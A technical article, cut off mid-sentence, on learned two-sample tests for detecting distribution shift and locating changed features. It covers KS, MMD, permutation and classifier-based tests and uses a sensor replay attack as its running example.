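# Learned two-sample tests for detecting distribution shift and finding the features that changed

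## The two-sample problem and distribution shift

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same probability distribution. Engineers use these tests to check whether the data a system now receives still resembles the data they built it on. The reference sample represents normal conditions, and the query sample is the data to check. If the two samples come from different distributions, there has been a distribution shift. A learned two-sample test trains a model on the two samples and bases the decision on the model's output.

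A replay attack on a sensor network can defeat the usual tools for detecting distribution shift. Suppose an attacker takes over one vibration sensor in a plant and sends the control room that sensor's readings from the day before. The sensor really produced every replayed value, and the values have the usual average and spread. Only their agreement with the other sensors is lost. When a nearby machine starts up, its other sensors jump and the replayed one does not. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2020) is built around this attack. In 2010, the Stuxnet malware replayed recorded normal data to a nuclear facility's monitoring system (Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis, 2025, *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*).

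Suppose two neighbouring sensors have normally distributed readings, each scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The difference between their readings has a standard deviation of about 0.45. Replaying old readings from one sensor reduces the correlation to 0 and raises the standard deviation of the difference to about 1.41, but each sensor's readings still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

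### Hypotheses, errors and power

Let p be the density of the reference distribution and q the density of the query distribution. Each data point is a list of d features (here, one reading per sensor), and each sample has n points. The two-sample problem is to choose between the null hypothesis, p = q, and the alternative, p ≠ q. A test reduces the two samples to one number, the test statistic, which tends to be larger when the distributions differ. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the statistic exceeds a threshold.

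The p-value is the probability, assuming p = q, of a statistic at least as large as the observed one. A small p-value means that equal distributions would rarely produce such data. It is not the probability that p = q. The level of a test, written α and often set to 0.05, is the maximum allowed false-positive rate. Rejecting whenever the p-value is at most α keeps the false-positive rate within this limit. Power is the probability that the test rejects when the distributions differ.

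The user of a test can choose its level but cannot choose its power in the same way. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives a construction that explains why. Suppose we draw n² points from p and let q be the distribution that picks one of those points at random. This q is discrete, so it is very different from a smooth density. Yet n draws from q will more likely than not contain no repeats, and in that case they are n independent draws from p, so no test can distinguish them from a sample taken directly from p. Starting with more than n² points can bring the probability of no repeats as close to 1 as we like. So at any fixed sample size there are differences that every test will miss, and a test can be called powerful only against particular kinds of difference. For the same reason, a failure to reject does not establish that p = q.

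### Testing one feature at a time

For a single feature the standard tool is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For every value t, take the fraction of reference readings at or below t and the fraction of query readings at or below t. The statistic is the largest gap between the two fractions:

Z = max over t of |F_p(t) − F_q(t)|

where F_p and F_q are those fractions as functions of t. For a continuous feature, the distribution of Z under the null hypothesis does not depend on what p is, so one formula gives the p-value for every application. With n = 1,000 readings in each sample, a gap of about 0.061 is enough to reject at level 0.05.

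An obvious approach with d features is to run one of these tests on each, but the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. For 25 independent sensors, each tested at level 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. The Bonferroni correction divides the overall level α by the number of tests, so we reject p = q only if the smallest of the d p-values is at most α/d. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the overall false-positive rate is at most d × α/d = α. This holds however the features depend on one another, which is why *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a widely used comparison of shift detectors on images, adopted the correction. Less strict corrections typically need assumptions about the dependence. Per-feature tests with a Bonferroni correction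 are still a common baseline, for instance in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025).

The correction reduces sensitivity. At n = 1,000, the gap needed to flag a single feature rises from 0.061 to about 0.083 with 25 features and to about 0.103 with 1,000. If the features are near-copies of each other, the correction is stricter than necessary, because it runs each test at level α/d even though d copies of one test are about as likely to produce a false alarm as one test.

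None of this is what goes wrong with the replayed sensor, though. Write x_j for the reading of the replayed sensor and x_−j for all the other readings. The attack turns p(x) into

q(x) = p(x_j) · p(x_−j)

which makes the replayed sensor independent of the rest. The marginal distribution of a feature is its distribution when one ignores all the others, and here every sensor has the same marginal distribution under q as under p. All d null hypotheses that the KS tests examine are therefore true. The procedure will raise an alarm at most 5% of the time, and a thousand times more data will not help. In simulations of the attack on 25 sensors, Kulinski and colleagues measured a recall of 0.00 for per-feature KS tests, at every strength of dependence that they tried. The argument does assume that the recording comes from comparable conditions. An attacker who plays quiet night-time readings during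 a busy shift changes the marginal distribution too, and a KS test can pick that up.

### Comparing whole data points

A test that is to catch the replay has to compare complete readings, all d values together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this by means of a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two points are, such as the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its square is

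MMD²(p, q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2·E[k(x, z)]

where E is the average, x and x′ are independent draws from p, and z and z′ are independent draws from q. In words: average similarity within the reference distribution, plus average similarity within the query distribution, minus twice the average similarity across the two. If p = q the terms cancel. For the Gaussian kernel the converse also holds, and MMD is zero only if p = q.

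For the two sensors with correlation 0.9 and the kernel k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/2), the terms of MMD² can be calculated exactly. Average similarity is 0.417 within the reference distribution, 0.333 within the query distribution after the replay, and 0.349 across the two, so MMD² = 0.417 + 0.333 − 2 × 0.349, or about 0.051. The replay has changed a quantity that depends on both sensors jointly, although neither sensor's own distribution has changed.

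In practice p and q are unknown, and the user replaces each average by an average over pairs of data points:

estimate of MMD² = [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} [k(x_i, x_j) + k(z_i, z_j)] − (2/n²) Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, z_j)

Leaving out the pairs with i = j removes a bias, since every point is perfectly similar to itself. The estimate can then be slightly negative when p = q. The number of pairs grows with n², so large samples take a lot of computation.

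### The permutation test

An estimate of 0.051 means little unless we know the distribution of estimates when p = q, called the null distribution. For the KS statistic, a formula gives this distribution. For MMD, it depends on the unknown p, so people usually use a permutation test.

1. Compute the statistic T on the two samples as they are.
2. Pool all 2n points and shuffle the labels, so that a random n of them count as reference points and the other n as query points.
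3. Compute T again with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled values, and let b be the number of them that are at least as large as the original T.
5. Report the p-value (b + 1)/(B + 1).

If p = q, every assignment of labels to the pooled points is equally likely (statisticians call the pooled sample exchangeable), so the original T is one of B + 1 interchangeable values and falls in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds at any sample size, which is why *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) uses the permutation procedure. It also holds however T is computed, so T can come from a trained model. But it requires exchangeability, which raw sensor streams often lack because readings taken seconds apart resemble each other.

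The formula (b + 1)/(B + 1) adds one to both counts because the original T counts as one of the values. The smallest p-value that B shuffles allow is therefore 1/(B + 1), or about 0.005 with 200 shuffles. Software often reports b/B instead, which can be exactly zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using b/B makes the real false-positive rate (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. For B = 20 and α = 0.05, this is 2/21, almost twice the intended rate.

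The error shrinks as B grows, but it becomes serious when someone runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth's example has 30,000 genes, 1,000 shuffles for each, and no real differences. About 30 genes will get a p-value of zero, and a Bonferroni correction leaves those values at zero. With the correct formula, a permutation test needs at least 20d − 1 shuffles to reject at level 0.05/d, which is 499 for 25 features and 15,679 for the 784 pixels of a small image. Users commonly choose B between 100 and 1,000, according to *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022), which proposes a version of MMD that avoids shuffling. That version runs hundreds of times faster but has somewhat less power.

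### Kinds of shift

When each data point also carries a target y that some model is meant to predict, it matters which part of the joint distribution has changed. (This y is a different thing from the label that marks a point as reference or query.)

- Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the features, q(x) ≠ p(x), while the relation between features and target, p(y|x), stays the same; *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and now works at night.
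- Label shift is a change in how often each target occurs, q(y) ≠ p(y), while the features that go with a given target, p(x|y), keep their distribution, as when a clinic sees more influenza in winter but the symptoms are the usual ones.
- Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same features now go with different targets.

No test on the features alone can detect a concept shift that leaves q(x) = p(x). Adding y as an extra column solves this, and the problem is then like that of the replayed sensor, where each column may look normal although the relation between columns has changed. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan et al., 2026) compares joint and per-column tests on 20 artificial data streams from five families, all with concept shifts and, by design, a stable p(x). MMD and tests based on random projections of the data detected the shift in every stream. KS tests with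 a Bonferroni correction detected it in three families and in no stream of the other two. The KS detections may be weak evidence that per-column tests can detect concept shift, because y was one of the columns and a change in its overall frequency is enough to trigger a KS test. In one of the three families, the software that generated the streams had accidentally rescaled the y column.

The results on these streams, which have at most nine columns, do not show that joint tests are better in general. Pullu and colleagues also reran part of the image benchmark of Rabanser and colleagues, and per-pixel KS tests did better there than MMD, a joint test, on one common kind of shift. With Gaussian noise on half of the query images, the median p-value of the KS tests fell below 0.05 from 200 images on, while that of MMD stayed above 0.05 up to 1,000 images, the largest number on which they ran it.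 Noise changes the distribution of single pixels, which a KS test measures directly, but an operator rarely knows beforehand what kind of shift to expect.

### Whether the samples differ, and in which features

Detection is deciding whether p and q differ, and localization is finding which features are responsible for the difference. A plant operator with a compromised sensor needs both, since someone has to inspect or reset that particular device.

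The tests above each handle one half of this problem badly. MMD gives a single number for all d features together, which doesn't identify the sensor that changed. Separate KS tests identify features, but only those whose marginal distributions have changed. The second question, which features changed, is also sometimes unanswerable. With only two sensors, replaying the first produces exactly the same joint distribution as replaying the second, namely two independent sensors with their usual marginals, so no amount of data is enough to determine which one to inspect. Adding a third sensor that correlates with both makes this possible, because it stays correlated with the sensor that was not replayed.

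Most research has gone into detection. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) reviews 118 ways of comparing datasets, with one class for kernel methods and another for classifier methods. Most learned detection tests train a classifier or tune a kernel to tell the two samples apart. Localization is less developed. Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Shift Localization Network*, still described the available methods as either inaccurate or too slow for large datasets with many features, though they were also presenting their own method.

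In 2020, Kulinski and colleagues addressed localization, the problem of finding which features changed, using density models instead of a classifier. They fitted a model to each sample and tested, for every feature, whether its distribution given all the other features had changed. Their method and classifier-based tests both rely on the density ratio q(x)/p(x), which is how much more likely a point is under the query distribution than under the reference distribution. The output of an ideal classifier for telling the samples apart determines this ratio, and the statistic that Kulinski and colleagues favoured measures how steeply the logarithm of the ratio changes along each feature.

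## Testing by training a classifier

MMD compares two samples through a kernel, and an unsuitable kernel can take away much of the test's power. A classifier two-sample test (C2ST) instead learns from the data how to compare the samples. The user trains a domain classifier, a model that predicts which of the two samples a data point came from, and measures its accuracy on held-out points. If p = q, a point's features carry no information about its origin, so the classifier can do no better than chance. Accuracy well above one half is therefore evidence of a distribution shift.

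### The five steps

The usual form of the test comes from *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) and starts with two samples of n points each.

1. Label every reference point 0 and every query point 1, and pool them.
2. Shuffle the 2n labelled points and split them into a training set and a held-out set of n_te points.
3. Train a classifier on the training set. Its output f(x), between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that x is a query point.
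4. Classify each held-out point as query if f(x) > 1/2 and as reference otherwise. The test statistic t is the fraction of correct answers.
5. Compute the p-value, which is the probability that pure guessing would give an accuracy of t or more, and reject p = q if it is at most α.

Step 3 works with any kind of classifier. The user may also try several and tune their settings, as long as they use only the training set.

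When one of the two sensors with correlation 0.9 is replayed, the two readings in a pair tend to lie further apart. Calling a pair "query" when its readings differ by more than about 0.72 is right 75% of the time, and the best possible rule reaches only about 76%. A small neural network can learn such a rule from labelled examples without being told that the difference between the readings matters. At 75% accuracy, a test on 30 held-out points detects the replay about nine times in ten at level 0.05.

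### The null distribution

Once training is over, the classifier is a fixed function, and the held-out points had no influence on it. If p = q, the label of a held-out point is independent of its features, so both labels have probability 1/2 whatever x is. The prediction at x therefore matches the label with probability 1/2. This is as true of an excellent classifier as of one that answers "query" every time. The number of correct answers behaves like the number of heads in n_te tosses of a fair coin:

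n_te · t ~ Binomial(n_te, 1/2)

One toss, counted as 0 or 1, has mean 1/2 and variance 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The average of n_te independent tosses has the same mean and a variance n_te times smaller. By the central limit theorem it is also close to normal when n_te is large, so

t ≈ N(1/2, 1/(4·n_te))

This result does not depend on the number of features, the type of classifier, or p. If the data points are independent and the held-out set was not used in training, a formula gives the null distribution, whereas MMD needs hundreds of shuffles to find it.

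Suppose a classifier labels 116 of 200 held-out points correctly, so its accuracy t is 58%. Under the null hypothesis, t has a standard deviation of 1/(2√200) ≈ 0.0354, so the result is z = 0.08/0.0354 ≈ 2.26 standard deviations above one half. The one-sided p-value is about 0.012 from the normal approximation and 0.014 from the exact binomial distribution. At level 0.05, the test rejects the null hypothesis when accuracy is at least about 55.8%.

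Reporting the accuracy next to the p-value is useful because the p-value can be small even when the classifier can barely tell the samples apart. An accuracy of 51% on 20,000 held-out points gives z ≈ 2.83 and a p-value of about 0.002, smaller than in the previous example.

### Earlier versions

Stolte and colleagues trace the idea of measuring the distance between distributions by a misclassification error back to the 1950s and 1960s. Friedman's *On Multivariate Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Testing*, presented at a physics conference in 2003, turned it into a general recipe for machine-learning classifiers. Friedman kept the classifier's numerical score for each point instead of a yes-or-no answer. This reduces the comparison from d dimensions to one, so an ordinary one-dimensional test, such as the KS test, can compare the scores of the two samples.

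Friedman gave two ways to get a valid p-value. The first trains the classifier on one part of the data and scores another part, so the standard null distribution of the one-dimensional test applies. The second trains and scores on the same points. That null distribution is then wrong, because a classifier separates its own training points too well even when p = q, so the user must run a permutation test and retrain the classifier after every shuffle. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's procedure uses the first method but tests the classifier's accuracy instead of its scores.

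In 2008, Hido, Idé and colleagues at IBM had already combined held-out accuracy with a binomial test in *Unsupervised Change Analysis Using Supervised Learning*. They wanted to explain changes in data, such as a company's customer profiles, as well as detect them. Their "virtual classifier" was usually a decision tree, whose branching rules a person can read. They estimated its accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the pooled data into ten parts and tests on each part a classifier trained on the other nine. Every point is tested once, but the ten classifiers share most of their training data, so the binomial distribution is only an approximation.

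### How large a difference the test can detect

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derived an approximate formula for power. Let the trained classifier have a true accuracy of 1/2 + ε, meaning its accuracy over an unlimited supply of new points. The held-out accuracy t then has mean 1/2 + ε and variance (1/4 − ε²)/n_te. The test rejects when t exceeds 1/2 + Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/(2√n_te), and the probability of this is

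power ≈ Φ( [ε√n_te − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2] / √(1/4 − ε²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(1 − α) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, about 1.645 for α = 0.05. The formula gives these values at level 0.05:

| True accuracy of the classifier | Power with 200 held-out points | Held-out points needed for power 0.8 |
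|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.14 | about 3,860 |
| 55% | 0.41 | about 620 |
| 58% | 0.73 | about 240 |
| 75% | over 0.99 | about 23 |

When the classifier's advantage over guessing, ε, is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of held-out points the test needs. The number of features d does not appear in the formula, but it affects how large an ε the classifier can reach with its training data.

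### Training data against test data

Both ε and n_te should be large, but using more points for training to raise ε leaves fewer for testing. Suppose a pool of 1,000 points is split in half and the resulting classifier has a true accuracy of 55%. The test's power on the 500 held-out points is about 0.72. If the user moves 300 of those points to the training set, the remaining 200 give the same power only if the extra training data raises the accuracy to about 57.9%. A simple classifier that has already learned what it can is unlikely to improve that much, but a flexible one that was short of data may do so easily. Lopez-Paz and Oquab likewise note that simple classifiers miss more complicated patterns but leave more data for testing.

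The best split depends on how accuracy grows with training data, which the user does not know beforehand. Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, settled on half and half as a sensible default. They also avoided the split for random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote. Each tree trains on a random resample of the data, and any given point is missing from about a third of these resamples. The trees that never trained on a point can vote on it, so every point serves for both training and testing. These "out-of-bag" errors depend on one another in a complicated way, so they used a permutation test instead of the binomial formula. In their simulations, the out-of-bag test had substantially more power than the test with a split. In one example with five features and 300 points per sample, the only change was a new correlation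 of 0.8 between two of the features. The out-of-bag test returned a p-value of 0.0099, the smallest possible with 100 shuffles.

Cross-validation works with any classifier. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) favours a version called cross-fitting over a single split because each classifier trains on more data. Cross-fitting needs an extra assumption, stability, which roughly means that changing one training point must not change the classifier much. The extreme case of cross-validation leaves out one point at a time. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) reports that a single split reduces power by a constant factor and conjectures that leaving one out could recover the lost power, though this requires training the classifier once per data point.

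How much splitting the data between training and testing matters seems to depend on the sample size. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) studied a related problem, testing whether two variables are independent. It found that methods using all the data for testing beat some of the learned methods on small datasets, but the learned methods did better on large ones. This fits the trade-off, since half of a large sample is still enough to test with.

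### The 2016 experiments

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried a neural network with a single hidden layer of 20 units and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a point by majority vote among the training points closest to it. Both classifiers are tiny by today's standards. More flexible versions brought no significant improvement.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab first checked false positives by drawing both samples from the same normal distribution, with n between 25 and 10,000 and 100 repetitions. All the tests kept to the 5% level, up to random variation. This is weak evidence, because with 100 repetitions a test whose true false-positive rate was 8% could easily pass. They also ran this check only on one-dimensional data, although a C2ST is meant to handle many features at once.

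The next experiment compared a normal distribution with Student's t-distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Both were scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 so that only the shape differed. The Kuiper test, a relative of the KS test specialised for one-dimensional data, missed the difference least often, but the neural-network C2ST and the mean-embedding (ME) test were close behind. The ME test is a kernel method that compares the two samples' average similarity to a few reference locations, which it chooses to make the difference stand out.

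An experiment on dependence is closer to the replay attack. Lopez-Paz and Oquab drew x from a standard normal distribution, set y = cos(δx) plus noise, and compared these pairs with pairs in which they had shuffled the y values, which destroys only the relation between x and y. The neural network needed the fewest samples to detect the difference. The nearest-neighbour classifier performed best when a larger δ made the curve oscillate faster. They compared the classifiers with the ME test and a fast version of MMD that uses only a small share of the pairs of points, so the result is weak evidence of how the full MMD would have done.

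Lopez-Paz and Oquab did include the full MMD in two experiments on real data, both taken from earlier work on the ME test. One used 5,903 papers from the NIPS machine-learning conference and tested whether papers from two subject categories differ. The other compared photographs of positive facial expressions (happy, neutral, surprised) with negative ones (afraid, angry, disgusted). The table shows the share of 500 trials in which each test rejected at level 0.01. In the last two rows, both samples came from the same source, so rejections there are false positives.

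| Comparison | C2ST, neural network | ME, tuned | MMD, full | MMD, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference / deep learning | 1.00 | 0.954 | 0.906 | 0.262 |
| Bayesian inference / learning theory | 1.00 | 0.990 | 1.00 | 0.238 |
| Bayesian inference / neuroscience | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.952 | 0.972 |
| Learning theory / deep learning | 1.00 | 0.956 | 0.876 | 0.500 |
| Learning theory / neuroscience | 1.00 | 0.960 | 1.00 | 0.538 |
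| Positive / negative faces | 0.997 | 0.998 | 1.00 | 0.578 |
| Bayesian inference / same category | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Faces / same mixture | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.008 |

The C2ST matched or beat the kernel tests on every pair of paper categories and came within a fraction of a percentage point of the best test on faces. The last two rows give some evidence on false positives in many dimensions, and the C2ST's rate was well below the 1% level in both. But these were easy problems, and several tests detected nearly every difference. The full MMD was also at a disadvantage. Hediger and colleagues point out that in this earlier work it used half of its data to tune its kernel, and that it might have done better with a standard kernel and all the data. Because the C2ST's main competitor also split its data, the table can't show how much power the C2ST loses by splitting.

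Such comparisons also tend to favor the new method. Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets*, note that the existing simulation studies, including Lopez-Paz and Oquab's, all come from papers proposing a new method and typically cover few scenarios and few competing methods.

A classifier can detect differences that don't matter for its user's purpose. In another experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab wanted to rank image generators by how hard their pictures were to tell from photographs. On raw pixels, every test separated the two almost perfectly, however convincing the pictures looked, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns in them. The rankings became informative only after the researchers replaced the pixels with features from a network trained on natural photographs. Friedman had noted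 in 2003 that two real datasets rarely have exactly the same distribution, and that with enough data a flexible classifier will find the difference, however small.

### When the test does not reject

An accuracy of 50% on 200 held-out points is good evidence that this classifier's true accuracy is below about 56%, but it is not evidence of how accurate another classifier could have been. If ε = 0, the power formula reduces to α, so the test rejects no more often than it would if p = q, even when p and q are very different.

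Logistic regression on the two replayed sensors is an example of this. It computes a weighted sum of the readings and turns the sum into a probability. Both sensors have mean 0 before and after the attack, so with enough data the best fit gives each a weight of zero. The accuracy stays at one half however many points the user collects, just as the rejection rate of the per-feature KS tests stays at their false-positive rate. Adding the product of the two readings as a third input fixes this, because the product's average falls from 0.9 to 0 after the replay.

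Hido and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulation. They generated two samples of 500 points with ten independent normal features, all with mean 0. The first feature had a standard deviation of 4 in one sample, the second feature did in the other, and every other standard deviation was 1. The best possible accuracy is about 0.84, achieved by classifying each point according to which of these two features is further from zero. A decision tree reached 0.797. Logistic regression reached 0.505, below the 0.527 needed to reject the null hypothesis, so a user who ran only that test would have missed the shift.

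This can also happen with real data. Hido and colleagues took 1,813 spam emails from a public dataset and compared the first half of the file with the second. The decision tree scored 0.548, above the rejection threshold of 0.520, while logistic regression scored 0.515, just below it.

A C2ST can miss a real difference even with a nonlinear classifier. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero, 2022) compared a full catalogue of astronomical objects with the subset whose measurements had a high signal-to-noise ratio. C2STs using a neural network or nearest neighbours still missed the difference at a high rate as the samples grew, while two tests that don't split the data, including the one the paper proposes, came to detect it reliably. The split is one plausible reason. Another is that the classifiers ran with their software's default settings,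 and tuning them might have changed the result.

Friedman pointed out that, with unlimited data, the procedure will eventually detect every difference if the classifier can approximate any pattern and a suitable one-dimensional test compares the scores. At realistic sample sizes, however, power can depend heavily on the choice of classifier. Friedman expected decision trees to do well when only a few features differ, and nearest-neighbour or kernel methods when many do. Hediger and colleagues later found that their random forests did very well when marginal distributions had changed, even in only a few features, but that kernel tests such as MMD had more power when the change was mostly in the dependence between features. An operator worried about replay attacks therefore has a reason not to rely on a random forest alone.

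Unequal sample sizes can also cause a test to miss a shift. With nine reference points for every query point, a classifier that maximises accuracy predicts "query" only where query points outnumber reference points, that is, where q(x) is more than nine times p(x). If the ratio never gets that high, the most accurate classifier predicts "reference" every time and scores 90%, the same as it would if p = q. Hediger and colleagues proved that a test based on this classifier can fail to detect a difference even with unlimited data. To fix this, they lower the cutoff for predicting "query" from 1/2 to the share of query points in the training set, here 0.1, and average the error rates of the two samples so that each counts equally.

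## What the classifier measures, and better statistics than accuracy

A domain classifier outputs a probability for every point, but accuracy uses only whether that probability is above or below one half. For an ideal classifier, the probability determines the density ratio q(x)/p(x) at each point, and tests that use the probability itself can often detect the same shift with less data.

### The ideal classifier

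Take a balanced pool, half reference points and half query points. Near any x, the two kinds of point occur in the proportion p(x) to q(x), so the probability that a point at x came from the query sample is

f*(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

An ideal classifier outputs exactly this value. The odds f*/(1 − f*) are then q(x)/p(x), and the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds, is the log density ratio:

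log[ f*(x) / (1 − f*(x)) ] = log[ q(x) / p(x) ]

The statistic Kulinski and colleagues favour uses the gradient of this function. If the pool is unbalanced, the odds are off by a known factor. With nine reference points for every query point, the logit is too low by log 9 (about 2.2) at every x, and adding log 9 corrects it.

For the two sensors with correlation 0.9, one of which is replayed, the log density ratio at readings x₁ and x₂ is

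log[ q(x) / p(x) ] ≈ 2.13(x₁² + x₂²) − 4.74·x₁x₂ − 0.83

Readings of 1 and −1 are about 3,500 times as likely after the replay as before it, so f* is 0.9997. Readings of 1 and 0.3 are 1.07 times as likely, so f* is 0.52. Logistic regression on the raw readings fails here because the formula contains only squares and a product.

The accuracy of the ideal classifier has a meaning too. Let A be the set of points that some classifier labels "query", and write P(A) and Q(A) for the probabilities that a reference point and a query point fall in A. The classifier is right about a share Q(A) of the query points and a share 1 − P(A) of the reference points, so

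accuracy = ½·Q(A) + ½·(1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½·[Q(A) − P(A)]

The ideal classifier's set A contains the points where q(x) > p(x). Adding any other point to A would raise P(A) at least as much as Q(A), so no other set makes the difference Q(A) − P(A) larger. This largest difference is the total variation distance (TV) between p and q, and therefore

best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

The best possible accuracy is 50% when the distributions are identical and 100% when they don't overlap. In the replay example it is about 76%, so TV is just over 0.5.

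### What an imperfect classifier measures

A trained classifier has its own set A, usually not the best one. The formula for accuracy still applies to it, and Q(A) − P(A) cannot exceed TV, so

TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

The accuracy of a real classifier thus gives a lower bound on how separable the two distributions are. In the replay example, the simple rule based on the difference between the readings is right 75% of the time, so TV is at least 0.50. Logistic regression is right 50% of the time, which gives only the bound TV ≥ 0.

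The bound depends on the classifier's true accuracy, which the user has to estimate from held-out points. If the classifier gets 116 of 200 points right, the estimated bound is 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16. With sampling error, the user can be 95% confident only that the true accuracy is above about 52.3% and TV is above about 0.045. The classifier's accuracy gives no matching upper bound on TV, because a better classifier might always exist.

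Training moves f(x) towards f*(x) only as far as the model's flexibility and the amount of data allow. A trained classifier's logit is therefore an estimate of the log density ratio, and it can be badly wrong for some inputs even when overall accuracy is good.

Accuracy also ignores how confident a good classifier is. The pair of readings 1 and 0.3 (f* = 0.52) counts as one vote for "query", and so does the pair 1 and −1 (f* = 0.9997), although the first is very weak evidence and the second is nearly conclusive. Near-ties like the first pair mostly add noise.

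### Ranking the held-out points

One replacement for accuracy is the rank-sum or Mann–Whitney statistic. In its rescaled form, machine-learning researchers know it as the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It is the share of all query–reference pairs in which the query point has the higher score. For m held-out query points z_i and m held-out reference points x_j,

AUC = (1/m²) Σ_i Σ_j [ 1{f(z_i) > f(x_j)} + ½·1{f(z_i) = f(x_j)} ]

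where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If p = q and there are no ties, the AUC has mean 1/2 and standard deviation √((2m + 1)/(12m²)). For m = 100 this is about 0.041, so the test rejects at level 0.05 when the AUC exceeds about 0.567.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 turns the AUC into the accuracy and loses information, because all comparisons between two points on the same side of the cutoff become ties. The AUC needs no cutoff, which helps when the samples have unequal sizes. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so a few extreme values can't dominate it. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) mention the rank-sum test in *AutoML Two-Sample Test* as an alternative to comparing average scores, but they left it out of their experiments, so their results don't measure how much power it adds.

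### Averaging the logits

Cheng and Cloninger (2019), in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, proposed the difference between the average logits of the two held-out samples:

T = (1/m) Σ_i logit f(z_i) − (1/m) Σ_j logit f(x_j)

Unlike accuracy, T gives confident predictions more weight than doubtful ones. For the ideal classifier, T estimates the average of log(q/p) under q minus its average under p. This difference is the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero only if p = q. In the replay example, it is 3.43 + 0.83 = 4.26.

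Cheng and Cloninger tested the mean logit on synthetic data and handwritten digits and reported that it outperformed network tests based on accuracy. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) found a less consistent advantage in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, which compared the two statistics with thresholds set by permutation. On a mixture of nine clusters whose shapes differ between the samples, power was 0.942 with the mean logit and 0.835 with accuracy. On particle-collision data with and without Higgs bosons, the mean logit had higher power with 3,000 points per sample (0.399 against 0.257) but lower power with 5,000 (0.447 against 0.592). Averaged over six sample sizes, the two were nearly equal, at 0.506 and 0.497.

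### The classification probability test

Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, started from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about an analyst who knows both densities. To decide whether a sample came from p or from q, the most powerful test at any given level adds up log[q(x)/p(x)] over the sample. The densities are unknown in practice, but a classifier estimates their ratio. With n_q query points, n_p reference points and an estimated probability f̂, the statistic is

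W₁ = (1/n_q) Σ_i log[ f̂(z_i) / (1 − f̂(z_i)) ] − log(n_q/n_p)

The sum runs over the query points only, and the last term corrects for unequal sample sizes. A second statistic, W₂, is the variance of f̂ over all the points. It can detect a difference between p and q because f*(x) is constant exactly when p = q.

Cai and colleagues use the whole pool both to fit the classifier and to compute the statistic, so they need a permutation test that refits the classifier after each shuffle. With 200 shuffles, their classifier tests took 8 to 64 seconds on a laptop, compared with 2 to 4 seconds for MMD.

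They compared the test with MMD and with accuracy tests, using random forests and support vector machines as classifiers. In one experiment with 100 features, only one feature differed between the samples. It was exponential in one sample and normal in the other, with the same mean and variance. The random-forest version had the most power, while MMD and both tests based on support vector machines detected no difference. In another experiment, the samples had the same means and variances, but the covariance between every two features was 0.01 in one sample and 0.21 in the other. Support vector machines did best in that case. The random-forest version also had the most power in separating positive from negative film reviews after the researchers had deleted the 50 most informative words. For a simple shift in the mean, MMD was among the best tests.

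The results favour probabilities over accuracy, but part of the gain may come from training on more data. The accuracy tests used two-fold cross-validation, so each of their classifiers trained on half the data, while the classifiers in the probability tests trained on all of it.

Cai and colleagues also argue that, with unlimited data, W₁ is as powerful as a test that uses both true densities. Their argument requires f̂ to approach the true probability uniformly over all x, a condition they call "somewhat strong and artificial". The proof is a sketch, and one step infers that W₁ equals the ideal statistic because the two are close, which does not follow. The argument gives a reason to try the test, but it does not establish that the test is optimal.

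### Choosing the function with the most power

Accuracy and the mean logit difference have the same form. Each takes a function h, fixed after training, and compares its average over the two held-out samples:

τ(h) = E_q[h] − E_p[h]

Such an h is called a witness function. If h is 1 for points labelled "query" and 0 for the others, τ is 2 × accuracy − 1. If h is the logit, τ is the mean logit difference. Kübler and colleagues worked out which h gives the most power. For balanced samples with N held-out points in total, the power at level α is approximately

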